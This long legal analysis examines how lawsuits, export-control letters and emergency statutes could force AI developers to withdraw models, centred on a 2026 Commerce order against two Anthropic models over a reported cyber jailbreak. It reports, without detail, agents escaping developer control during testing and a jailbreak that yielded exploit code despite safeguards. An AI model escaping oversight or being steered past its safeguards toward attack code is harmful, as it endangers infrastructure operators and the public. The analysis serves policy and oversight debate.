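**The nonprofits' suit** seeks the broadest order. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs want a judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the complaint lists five practices as unlawful, including the use of AI systems to improve themselves and the development of superintelligence, according to *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The complaint also quotes the companies' executives on the dangers of AI. As of the day after the filing,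 no court had ruled and no company had filed a response.

The plaintiffs must first show that they have standing to sue. Since 2004, this law has required private plaintiffs to have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. The California Supreme Court relaxed that rule in 2023 for organisations that divert staff time to counter a practice, so these groups may qualify. They will find it harder to persuade one trial judge to halt an industry. The companies can point out that in 2025 California's legislature required frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but did not prohibit development. Even if the plaintiffs won a halt to new models, those already deployed could stay in service.

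**California's suit** is stronger. The attorney general does not have to show financial loss, and the suit concerns events that have already happened, centred on the July attack on Hugging Face. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly. The state seeks $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation. Each entity would owe $200,000 if a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, or $25 billion if it counted a misleading statement once for each of ten million users.

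OpenAI's spokesman told Boone that California's suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That may be true, but it is a weak defence to a claim that OpenAI misled the public.

Courts disagree about whether selling a lawful product can be a public nuisance. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held paint makers liable for promoting lead paint for use in homes when they knew it was dangerous. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to apply nuisance law to the marketing of opioids. California's precedent favours the state, but the paint makers had to pay for a clean-up. The court didn't need to order them to stop selling lead paint, because it was already banned. OpenAI could also comply with an order about how it tests agents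 while leaving ChatGPT online.

The eight states' suits are the only ones aimed mainly at a product in public use, ChatGPT. The states say that OpenAI designed the chatbot to be overly agreeable and misled consumers about its safety, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). They want changes to how it operates, and Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026) adds that they seek fines of up to $50,000 per violation and the deletion of user data. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that the same legal approach won $942 million from Meta. Given that record, the most likely outcome is money and new safeguards rather than a withdrawal.

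### Whether a state court could withdraw a model nationwide

A state court can give orders to a company within its jurisdiction, and those orders can in principle cover what the company does elsewhere. But state law usually protects the state's own residents, and the Constitution limits a state's power to punish conduct that is lawful in other states. If an Iowa judge ordered OpenAI to stop offering ChatGPT, which is more than the state has asked for, the order would most likely cover only people in Iowa.

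OpenAI could obey that order without going offline elsewhere. Companies can sort users by location fairly well from their internet addresses, whereas Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality in June 2026. When Italy's privacy regulator acted against ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI blocked Italian users for about four weeks and kept serving everyone else. Some Iowans would get around such a block by making their connection appear to come from another state.

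California is the main exception. Several leading developers have their headquarters there, and courts have allowed claims under the state's Unfair Competition Law over wrongful conduct in California that harmed people elsewhere. A judge in San Francisco could order a local developer to stop serving a model to anyone. The developer would object that one state was setting national policy, and the federal government, which already has a task force to challenge state AI laws, might support the developer. But the developer would have to obey the order until a higher court suspended it. None of the plaintiffs has yet persuaded a judge to order a withdrawal, even within one state.

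### How quickly a judge can act

A full trial takes years, so a plaintiff who wants a model offline needs emergency relief. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff who asks a federal court for a preliminary injunction must show four things:

1. The plaintiff is likely to win the case.
2. The plaintiff is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order.
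3. The balance of hardships favours the plaintiff.
4. The order is in the public interest.

When the government is a party, courts generally treat the balance of equities and the public interest as one factor. A judge applies much the same test to a temporary restraining order as to a preliminary injunction. The judge can issue a restraining order without hearing the other side, but only if sworn evidence shows that irreparable injury would occur before the other side could be heard.

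A judge usually rules on a restraining order within hours or a few days. In federal court, an order issued without notice lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it for another 14. A preliminary injunction typically takes two to six weeks because both sides submit evidence, and complicated cases take longer. California sued Uber and Lyft in May 2020 over their treatment of drivers as contractors, and a judge granted a preliminary injunction 97 days later. The companies threatened to stop service in the state, and an appeals court suspended the injunction hours before the shutdown was due to begin.

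A federal judge normally requires private plaintiffs to post security to cover the defendant's losses if the injunction turns out to be wrong. The United States does not have to post any. If a withdrawal cost the developer $10 million a day, two weeks would cost $140 million, far more than most nonprofits could guarantee. Judges sometimes accept a token amount in public interest cases.

### Secret evidence in front of a judge

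In the running example, the Justice Department could file suit on Saturday and ask the judge on duty for a restraining order. The order could cover every American user, and fines for contempt would not be subject to the low statutory limits that weaken the recall agencies' orders. If the order kept the model offline for two weeks, that might be long enough to fix the jailbreak.

A neutral judge could also help both sides. The company disputes the officials' evidence and may suspect their motives, particularly after the government's quarrels with Anthropic. The company and its users would have a harder time dismissing a judge's findings. If the officials had exaggerated the danger, the judge could stop them before 200 million people lost a service.

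But the officials would have to prove their case within days, and some parts are much harder to prove than others. They could demonstrate the jailbreak in a closed courtroom in a few minutes. They would need engineers and a replica control system to show that the attacks would work against real water utilities. Evidence that someone hostile intends to use the jailbreak might come from intelligence that the government will not show the developer. A judge can read such evidence alone, but the developer then cannot answer it. The statute for handling classified evidence in court covers criminal trials, not civil suits.

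A judge quickly accepted secret technical evidence in *United States v. Progressive* (1979), when the government sued a magazine that planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. He issued a restraining order on 9 March and a preliminary injunction on 26 March, relying partly on sealed statements from officials. He reasoned that a mistake in the magazine's favour might be impossible to undo. The government dropped the case that September, after a newspaper published similar information.

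The officials in the running example could argue that the harm would be irreversible, as the government did in 1979, and they could share their evidence with California's attorney general, who can use a broader law. But the government in 1979 had the Atomic Energy Act, which restricted the information in the article and expressly allowed injunctions. A federal judge could accept all of the officials' evidence and still find that the developer was breaking no law.

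## Using export controls: the June 2026 order against Anthropic

A judge would ask whether the developer in the running case was breaking any law. Officials can avoid that question by using export-control law, which lets the Commerce Department create a new legal duty overnight. Export controls limit which goods, software and technology Americans may send abroad or share with foreigners. Congress created the current system in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and the department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs it through the Export Administration Regulations. In June 2026 the department used this system against a deployed AI model for the first time.

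### From launch to return

On Tuesday 9 June 2026, Anthropic launched two versions of the same model. Fable 5 went to the general public with filters that blocked most work on computer security. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners, for defending computer systems. The government had helped test Fable 5 before the launch and approved it, according to a person close to the company whom Reuters quoted in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

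The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience. The order took effect immediately and covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Within hours, the company disabled both models for every customer but kept its older models online.

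That Sunday, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts wrote to the government in Anthropic's support. The company's technical staff talked to officials almost daily and met them at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick wrote in a second letter that the talks had "yielded significant progress". He lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026), but Fable 5 stayed offline.

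On 30 June, Lutnick announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", ending them after 18 days (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

The government's side comes mainly from David Sacks, a former White House official, whose account Rozenshtein relays. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable 5. Officials then asked Anthropic to fix the vulnerability or pull the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

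Anthropic described a much smaller problem on 12 June. It said that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, which were minor and already known. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which Anthropic published on 30 June, helps the government's case by adding that Fable 5 had, in one instance, also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. But every other model that Anthropic tested could write the same code, including its own small model Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

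Neither of Anthropic's posts mentions an earlier request to fix or pull the model, so the company has not directly denied refusing one. Both accounts may be true. If Anthropic was convinced that weaker models could do the same thing, it would have seen no reason to take its newest model offline, and officials who took the report seriously would have called that a refusal.

Anthropic has the better published evidence on the severity of the jailbreak. It named models that other people can test. It also reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". But officials may have had other reasons for the order. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* attributed it to concerns that a group linked to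 China had accessed Mythos. That would explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass.

### What Anthropic changed before the order ended

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, to detect the technique in Amazon's report. The classifier blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, and blocked requests go to an older model. But it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

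The company also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much more it lets a user do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can obtain it. No such scale existed on 12 June, so the government and the company had no agreed way to judge how serious the jailbreak was.

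Lutnick's letter of 30 June listed three commitments by Anthropic, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer suing over the order. Anthropic would detect and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future model releases, and report malicious activity. Separately, the company promised to give government partners early access to its most advanced new models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, but he set no criteria for judging either.

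The export order therefore led to promises about how Anthropic would launch models to everyone, including Americans. No statute lets the Commerce Department demand such promises directly, and they seem inconsistent with the June executive order's assurance about licensing.

### How a letter creates a licence requirement

The Bureau of Industry and Security usually publishes its controls as general rules. It lists items that need a licence for particular destinations, and it forbids exports for certain uses, such as building missiles. The Bureau can also send one company an is-informed letter, telling it that a particular export now needs a licence. It does not have to publish the letter or invite comments first, and the requirement applies as soon as the company receives the letter.

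Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. The Anthropic letter was broader because it named no buyer or country and applied to every foreign person.

The order could apply to foreigners inside the United States because of the rule on deemed exports. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If an engineer in Seattle shows controlled designs to a Canadian colleague on a work visa, the designs count as exported to Canada. According to the bureau's *Deemed Exports*, the rule does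 not apply to US permanent residents or to people with certain protected status, such as refugees.

Lutnick cited two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the U.S. Code, requires the Secretary to control exports of "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. It allows interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required". An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

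The second is a regulation, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*. Under paragraph (b), the Bureau can require a licence for "specific exports" when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia, Venezuela, Iran and North Korea. The Bureau reviews applications for these licences with a presumption of denial, so in practice the requirement is close to a ban.

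The letter, as Anthropic understood it, was lawful only if export law controlled AI models, answering a user's prompt counted as exporting or releasing the model, and a risk involving a few countries' military intelligence justified restrictions on all foreigners.

### Whether a model is a controlled item

Export law controls physical goods, software and technology. Rozenshtein says model weights fit these categories most easily, because whoever has the weights has the technology itself. Section 744.22 applies to any item subject to the regulations, whether or not the Bureau has put it on a control list. So it matters little here that the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the Biden-era rule on exports of model weights.

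A control on weights would not have affected ordinary users, because the weights of a hosted model never leave the provider's servers. It would mainly have affected foreign employees who work with the weights directly, possibly including some of the researchers needed to fix the jailbreak. Lutnick's letter went further and covered the models themselves. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use an item, and Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick did not identify the item.

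Section 4817 also limits the Secretary to controlling technology that federal agencies have identified through a joint process that includes a period for public comment. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). That is a reasonable answer under section 744.22, which requires no such review, but under section 4817 the department would still need to show that the agencies had identified this technology earlier. The department could cite a 2018 notice in which the Bureau sought comments on a list of possible emerging technologies that included AI. However, the Bureau was asking the public whether a broad field contains sensitive technology, not identifying the two models, which were launched eight years later.

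Anthropic could also have argued that the regulations did not apply to Fable 5, because they do not cover software that a company has published. The Harvard Law Review calls this a plausible defence, given how widely people used the model. The defence would be much stronger for an open-weight model, which users can download, because users of Fable 5 received only its answers. It is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's best argument on the next question, that users never received the software at all. And it probably could not have covered Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use.

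Section 4817 itself contains a less obvious limit. It forbids the Secretary to use that section to control technology described in section 1702(b), a list of exemptions from emergency sanctions that includes "informational materials" such as books and films. The export regulations generally lack this protection, which the Harvard Law Review treats as a feature of sanctions law, but Congress wrote it into one of the two provisions that Lutnick cited. A court would still have to decide whether a model or its answers count as informational materials, and the exemption excludes some items controlled for security reasons.

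### Whether answering a prompt releases the model

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release* defines a release of technology or software as occurring when a foreign person's inspection of an item reveals technology or source code, or when people exchange either orally or in writing. Someone who asks Fable 5 for a holiday itinerary sees neither the weights nor the source code. In 2016 the Bureau explained that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because such access reveals nothing.

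The Bureau had also issued three advisory opinions on cloud computing, in which a provider runs programs on its own servers for customers elsewhere:

- In October 2008 a provider asked whether export rules applied to selling computing power over the internet. The following January the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) answered that this was a service outside the regulations, as long as the provider sent no controlled software or technology to the user. The provider therefore did not have to ask about customers' nationality.
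- In 2011 the question was about foreign staff who maintain a cloud company's servers. Learn Export Compliance summarises the answer: their work is not a deemed export of the customers' data on those servers, though giving them other controlled technology could be.
- In 2014 a company asked about foreign customers who use an application in the cloud without downloading it. In Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), the answer was that no export of software takes place, even if a foreign government uses certain restricted encryption software.

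A hosted model works much like the 2014 application. The user sends data to an American server, which processes it and returns the result. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* calls the question tricky and metaphysical, because a foreign customer can use the program as if it were installed at home. Still, companies have relied on the opinions for years, and the Bureau kept all three on its website.

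The treatment of object code supports the same conclusion. Programmers write human-readable source code, which a computer converts into object code it can run. Releasing source code to a foreigner in the United States can be a deemed export, but the rule expressly excludes object code. It would be odd if a developer could give a visiting Canadian a working copy of a program without a licence but needed one to let the same person type questions into it.

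A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would fill this gap by letting the Bureau control foreigners' remote access to American technology. The House passed it in January 2026, and it was still pending at the end of June. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that the Bureau does not yet have this power. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power an agency already claims.

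The Commerce Department's best replies concern what a model's answers can contain. One is based on distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories copied its models' abilities this way. The department could argue that if enough answers amount to a copy of the model, then access to the model amounts to release. The Harvard Law Review responds that an expert can also reconstruct source code from object code, with effort, yet the rule excludes object code. The distillation argument is also much weaker for a customer who sends ten questions a day than for one who sends millions of automated questions.

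Rozenshtein raises a stronger reply, which treats individual answers as the technology. If Fable 5 gives a foreign user information needed to build a controlled hacking tool, the user has received that information, and it no longer matters whether the model itself was released. The regulations already control some technology for developing "intrusion software", with exceptions for reporting vulnerabilities and responding to incidents. The Bureau also left room for this view in its 2014 opinion, where it wrote that technology might be exported even though software was not.

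This theory would support a licence requirement for some answers, but Lutnick required one for the whole model. To justify that, the department would have to argue that only a complete ban would work because Anthropic's safeguards were too unreliable to keep dangerous answers from foreigners. The strength of that argument depends mainly on how severe the jailbreak was. A complete ban is hard to defend if Anthropic is right that the technique exposed nothing beyond what weaker models could already do. If Sacks is right, the department's argument is reasonable, although it would still be restricting answers that no model had yet given.

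The department might have done better with section 744.6, which covers certain services by Americans even when nothing is exported. In its 2009 opinion, the Bureau warned cloud companies that this section could apply to them if they knew they were directly assisting missile or chemical and biological weapons work. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) added controls on Americans' activities connected with foreign military intelligence. In a letter based on section 744.6, the department could have told Anthropic to stop serving users involved in these activities without claiming that a model's answer is an export, but the letter would not easily have covered other users.

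### Whether foreign military intelligence justifies a ban on all foreigners

Section 744.22 defines "military-intelligence user" and "military-intelligence use" narrowly. A military-intelligence user is an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of a country's armed services or national guard, such as Russia's GRU. A military-intelligence use means developing, producing, operating or maintaining certain military items in support of such an organisation. Neither definition covers ordinary civilian use, such as a teacher in Portugal asking a chatbot to mark essays.

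The department has a good factual argument. The rule covers military-intelligence users of the listed countries "wherever located". An officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, could hide his identity by opening an account through a front company in Portugal or making his connection appear to come from there. If Anthropic could not tell such an officer from an ordinary user, every foreign account carried some risk of diversion. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the fear a factual basis, but calls the worldwide requirement unprecedented.

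But an officer who can pose as a Portuguese teacher can also pose as an American one, so the same reasoning would justify closing the service to Americans, which export law does not allow. The section also refers to "specific exports", and section 4817 requires the Secretary to consider the countries and end users involved. There is little sign that the Secretary did so in a requirement that treats every country and user alike.

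The order also covered people the government had no apparent reason to fear. It cut off the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that was testing the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Two weeks later, Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, which he could have done in the first letter.

The department had a sound case for controlling who receives the weights, a weak one for treating all use of the model as a release, and an even weaker one for applying the requirement to every foreigner. Its case would have been much stronger if Lutnick had limited the letter to users in the listed countries and identified the dangerous outputs.

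### Why Americans lost access

Lutnick did not forbid Anthropic to serve Americans in the United States. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) reports that the directive "did not order a general public shutdown". The letter mentioned "transfer (in-country)", which in export law means a change of user or use within a foreign country, not within the United States. Americans lost access to the models because Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time and could face penalties for each mistake.

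Online services can sort most users by location, as OpenAI did when it blocked users in Italy in 2023, so the problem was narrower than it seems. The table compares who needed a licence under the letter with who would have lost access if Anthropic had simply blocked connections from abroad.

| User | Did the letter require a licence? | Would a block on foreign connections have cut them off? |
|---|---|---|
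| US citizen in Ohio | No | No |
| Permanent resident in Ohio | No | No |
| Canadian on a work visa in Ohio | Yes, as a deemed export | No |
| Canadian in Toronto | Yes | Yes |
| US citizen visiting Toronto | Yes, on a literal reading, because the letter covered "any destination" | Yes |

Blocking users by location gives the right result for everyone except the Canadian in Ohio. Some users abroad would disguise their location, but that is a familiar problem with online location restrictions. If the order had covered only exports to other countries, Anthropic could probably have kept Fable 5 running in the United States. The domestic shutdown therefore depended on the deemed export rule, where the legal case was especially weak because the exclusion of object code applies to that rule.

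If Anthropic had already checked every user's passport or residence card, it would have blocked the foreign accounts on the evening of 12 June and kept serving Americans. The order would then have restricted users, and anyone in the United States who had the right papers and knew the jailbreak could have kept using it. That result would have served officials well, with far less disruption, if they were worried about foreign intelligence services. But the order would have failed if they wanted the model fixed or pulled, as Sacks says they did.

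Business customers would have complicated matters because Anthropic may know that a company is American without knowing which of its employees are. Lutnick's second letter avoided the problem by approving whole organisations, including their foreign staff. A developer could also ask business customers to sort their own employees, as defence contractors already do.

Developers now have a reason to build such checks, which would protect their American business from a similar order. Users would lose some privacy, and many would dislike having to show a passport to use a chatbot. As more developers add these checks, a future Commerce Secretary will be able to achieve less with a letter like Lutnick's.

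### The lawsuit and Congress's questions

Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated instead of suing. It was already in court over the Pentagon's decision to designate it a supply chain risk. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued over the order on 23 June in federal court in Washington. Legion is American, but some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", asked the judge to set the order aside, and said it would also seek an injunction.

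Legion argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and the law on economic emergencies, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It would have had serious difficulty winning, because Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging federal agencies. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), the federal appeals court in Washington held that a company on an export blacklist could still argue that officials had exceeded their powers, but only by showing an extreme and nearly unmistakable error. Legion would therefore have had to show more than that the Commerce Department had the weaker reading of "release".

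No judge ruled on that question. Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. An order that lasts 18 days can easily end before a court rules on it, and a developer negotiating to restore access has little reason to provoke the regulator by filing its own suit.

Two Democratic and two Republican members of the House put twelve questions to Lutnick in a letter dated 18 June (U.S. House of Representatives, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what evidence supported the finding about military intelligence, whether other public models had the same abilities, whether anyone had first asked the developer to act voluntarily, and whether the department had followed the public process that section 4817 requires.

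At the July hearing, Representative Pramila Jayapal asked Kessler about a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House before the order. Kessler would not confirm the report. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, which another part of the department had carried out. Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew the Bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the process in the June executive order.

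This was the clearest official statement that the government saw export controls as a way to enforce a scheme it calls voluntary. In a letter on 3 August, five Democratic senators asked whether the administration would again use export controls against foreigners inside the United States, and how a company could appeal (U.S. Senate, 2026). They accepted that the government might have had real security concerns and urged it to work with Congress on a public framework.

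No second order of this kind against an AI developer had become public by early December. That is only modest evidence that the department has abandoned the theory, because is-informed letters are private and a developer that complies quickly may never mention one. The department could also extend the policy to all developers. Mayer Brown notes that the Bureau could publish technical thresholds using a temporary category on its control list for items it has not yet classified.

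### An export order in the running case

On Friday night, the Secretary of Commerce could send the company a letter much like Lutnick's. The letter would need no judge or vote and would take effect on arrival, making it the fastest binding order the officials have found so far. The Secretary would have to find an unacceptable risk that the model will reach foreign military intelligence. The officials' evidence is about a jailbreak that anyone might use, so they would need more, such as intelligence that a listed country's military was probing American water systems. The draft severity scale would help them explain that this jailbreak is worse than the one in Fable 5 because it produces working attacks.

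The penalties are far heavier than those of the FTC or the recall agencies. A wilful violation can bring a fine of $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. Civil penalties require no proof of intent and can reach $300,000 per violation, before adjustment for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction. If the government counted each foreign user as a violation, serving 10,000 of them could cost the company $3 billion. The Bureau could also bar the company from taking part in other exports for up to 180 days without first hearing its side.

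The company might still refuse. In a criminal trial, the government would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the company knew it was breaking the law. The company's lawyers would show the jury three opinions in which the Bureau said that using software in the cloud does not export it. Few executives would want to risk 20 years in prison on that defence, so the threat of prosecution would probably make the company comply even though the legal theory is doubtful.

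But the company can obey without withdrawing the model. Over the weekend it could block connections from abroad and suspend every American account until the user proved citizenship or permanent residence. The Secretary would then have no export left to forbid. The company would lose many customers at first, perhaps most of them on the first day, but those who sent in their documents would return within days or weeks. An attacker in Ohio with an American passport could then use the jailbreak as before. The Remote Access Security Act, if Congress passed it, would settle the argument over foreign users but would not affect that attacker's access.

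## Using national emergency powers against a US developer

An export order cannot keep Americans from using the model. To do that, officials could try three broad statutes that Congress wrote for wars and other emergencies: the Defense Production Act of 1950, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), and section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934. Depending on the statute, the President must first make a finding about national defence, declare a national emergency or proclaim a threat of war.

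In 2024 Bullock and colleagues thought it "reasonably likely" that the government would use the compulsory part of the Defense Production Act for AI oversight, and unlikely that it would use section 706. They were not predicting whether a court would allow either use.

### Priority orders and allocation orders

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in the first months of the Korean War so that the armed forces could get steel, aluminium and machinery ahead of civilian customers. Title I of the Act gives the President two separate powers over private companies.

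The first power is to issue priority orders, which move a government contract to the front of the queue. If the Army needs 1,000 trucks and a manufacturer has promised this month's output to a delivery company, the manufacturer must build the Army's trucks first. Agencies use these orders routinely. A priority order to an AI developer would get the government faster access to a model, but it would not help officials take the model offline.

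The other power is to "allocate materials, services, and facilities" in any manner, on any conditions and to any extent the President considers necessary or appropriate to promote the national defence. An allocation order specifies who gets a resource and what they may use it for. During the Korean War, the government used such orders to divide copper and aluminium between military and civilian factories.

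Neither power requires a war or a declared emergency. The President only has to judge that the order serves the national defence, which now covers far more than the armed forces. Congress has amended the Act since 1950, as Levin (2025) described to a House subcommittee, and the current definition, quoted by Bullock and colleagues, includes "critical infrastructure protection and restoration". Keeping attackers out of water utilities easily fits that wording.

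### Whether an allocation order can tell a company to stop

The Commerce Department's rules for allocation orders date from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014), and they appear to let officials order a model's withdrawal. One type of allocation order, a directive, requires a person "to take or refrain from taking certain actions", according to eCFR's *Allocation Actions*. The examples include stopping production of an item and prohibiting the use of selected services. A directive to stop serving a model would therefore take a form the rules already recognize.

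The same rules restrict when the department may issue one:

- There must be a supply problem. Either priority orders cannot meet the needs of national defence, or using them would severely disrupt supplies for the normal economy.
- The department may not use allocation orders to ration materials or services at the retail level.
- It must spread the orders fairly among suppliers, and may not make any company give up a disproportionate share of the civilian market.
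- It must first write a plan that states the objective, lists what it will allocate and assesses the effect on civilians.
- Each order must have a start date and an end date.

The officials could write the plan over a weekend and choose an end date two weeks away, but they would struggle to meet the other conditions. There is no shortage, the service is retail, and the order would take away one developer's entire public market while leaving its competitors alone.

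The Act also bars the President from using Title I to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market without finding that the material is "scarce and critical" and that the government cannot otherwise meet defence needs without causing appreciable hardship. A chatbot that 200 million people can open at any moment is not scarce. The officials could answer that this limit refers only to a "material", while a hosted model is a service, which the Act treats separately. That is a plausible reading of the statute, but it doesn't avoid the department's own rule against retail rationing, which also names services.

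The Secretary of Commerce could change the rule. The Act allows temporary regulations without prior public comment when circumstances are urgent. But a judge would see that the department had rewritten its standards over a weekend to fit one company.

### A power to supply or a power to ban

The developer's main argument would be that Congress gave the President a power to secure supplies, not to ban products. Critics raised a similar objection to President Biden's 2023 AI order, which used the Defense Production Act to make developers report on their training runs and safety tests. They said the Act is about production, not restriction. Bullock and colleagues called that objection legally dubious. It was dubious against a reporting requirement, because the companies could carry on as before, but it has much more force against an order to shut down a service.

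The officials have some historical support. In October 1942 the War Production Board ordered most American gold mines to close, under a wartime statute whose allocation wording Congress largely reused in 1950. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Supreme Court held that the government did not owe the mine owners compensation. More recently, the Federal Emergency Management Agency relied on the allocation power in April 2020 to stop companies from exporting certain masks and medical gloves without its approval, although Bullock and colleagues describe the power as unused since the end of the Cold War.

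Allocation orders can forbid activities and even close businesses. But the Board closed the gold mines to free machinery and miners for metals the war effort needed more, and the emergency agency kept masks in the country because American hospitals were running out. Neither thought the product was dangerous. In the running case, officials want people to stop using the model, and withdrawing it would not free up anything the government needs.

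The government could try to fix this by basing the order on the scarcity of computing capacity. Bullock and colleagues suggested that the government might order companies that fail its safety requirements to put other work ahead of developing dangerous models. Here, the department could direct the developer to move its servers from the public chatbot to searching water utilities' software for flaws, which would take the chatbot offline as a side effect.

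This is the best version of the officials' case, because the rules expressly mention diverting facilities from one purpose to another. The argument would work if the utilities needed all the computing capacity. They almost certainly do not, since the servers were answering 200 million people. The developer could offer half the servers and run the chatbot on the rest. A judge would then ask whether the search for flaws was the real reason for the order.

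The developer should win this argument, though not easily. The words "upon such conditions, and to such extent" are extremely broad, and James Baker, a former military appeals judge, thinks they are the kind that government lawyers "sneak into legislation when no one is watching". But the power is still a power to allocate, and it is hard to say what the government would be allocating, or to whom, by ordering a shutdown.

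### The February 2026 threat against Anthropic

The government has threatened once to use Title I against an AI company, to compel supply rather than withdrawal. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. He said he would otherwise invoke the Act to make Anthropic provide its technology on those terms.

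Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes two demands the Pentagon could make. If it wanted the same model without the contractual limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, it could argue it was only changing the conditions of an existing service. Requiring Anthropic to retrain the model without its safeguards would look much more like demanding a new product, which the Act does not clearly allow. The Commerce Department's rules normally let a company reject a priority order for "a service not performed".

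A withdrawal order avoids that difficulty because the developer would not have to make anything. But officials who used the Act to withdraw a model would be using a statute about essential supplies against a service they want nobody to have. Rozenshtein's article discusses a similar contradiction. He found it hard to reconcile calling Anthropic a supply chain risk with claiming that its technology was so essential that the government must compel access.

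No court considered the threat. Lawfare reported that by that Friday the administration had apparently dropped it in favour of the supply chain designation. Two Democratic senators had already objected. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026), Elizabeth Warren said that Congress had passed the Act to mobilize the country's resources, "not to give Donald Trump and Pete Hegseth tools to extort American companies". The threat might still have worked on a less stubborn company. Baker has pointed out that officials can sometimes get what they want just because they might have a power.

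### The Act's expiry date and penalties

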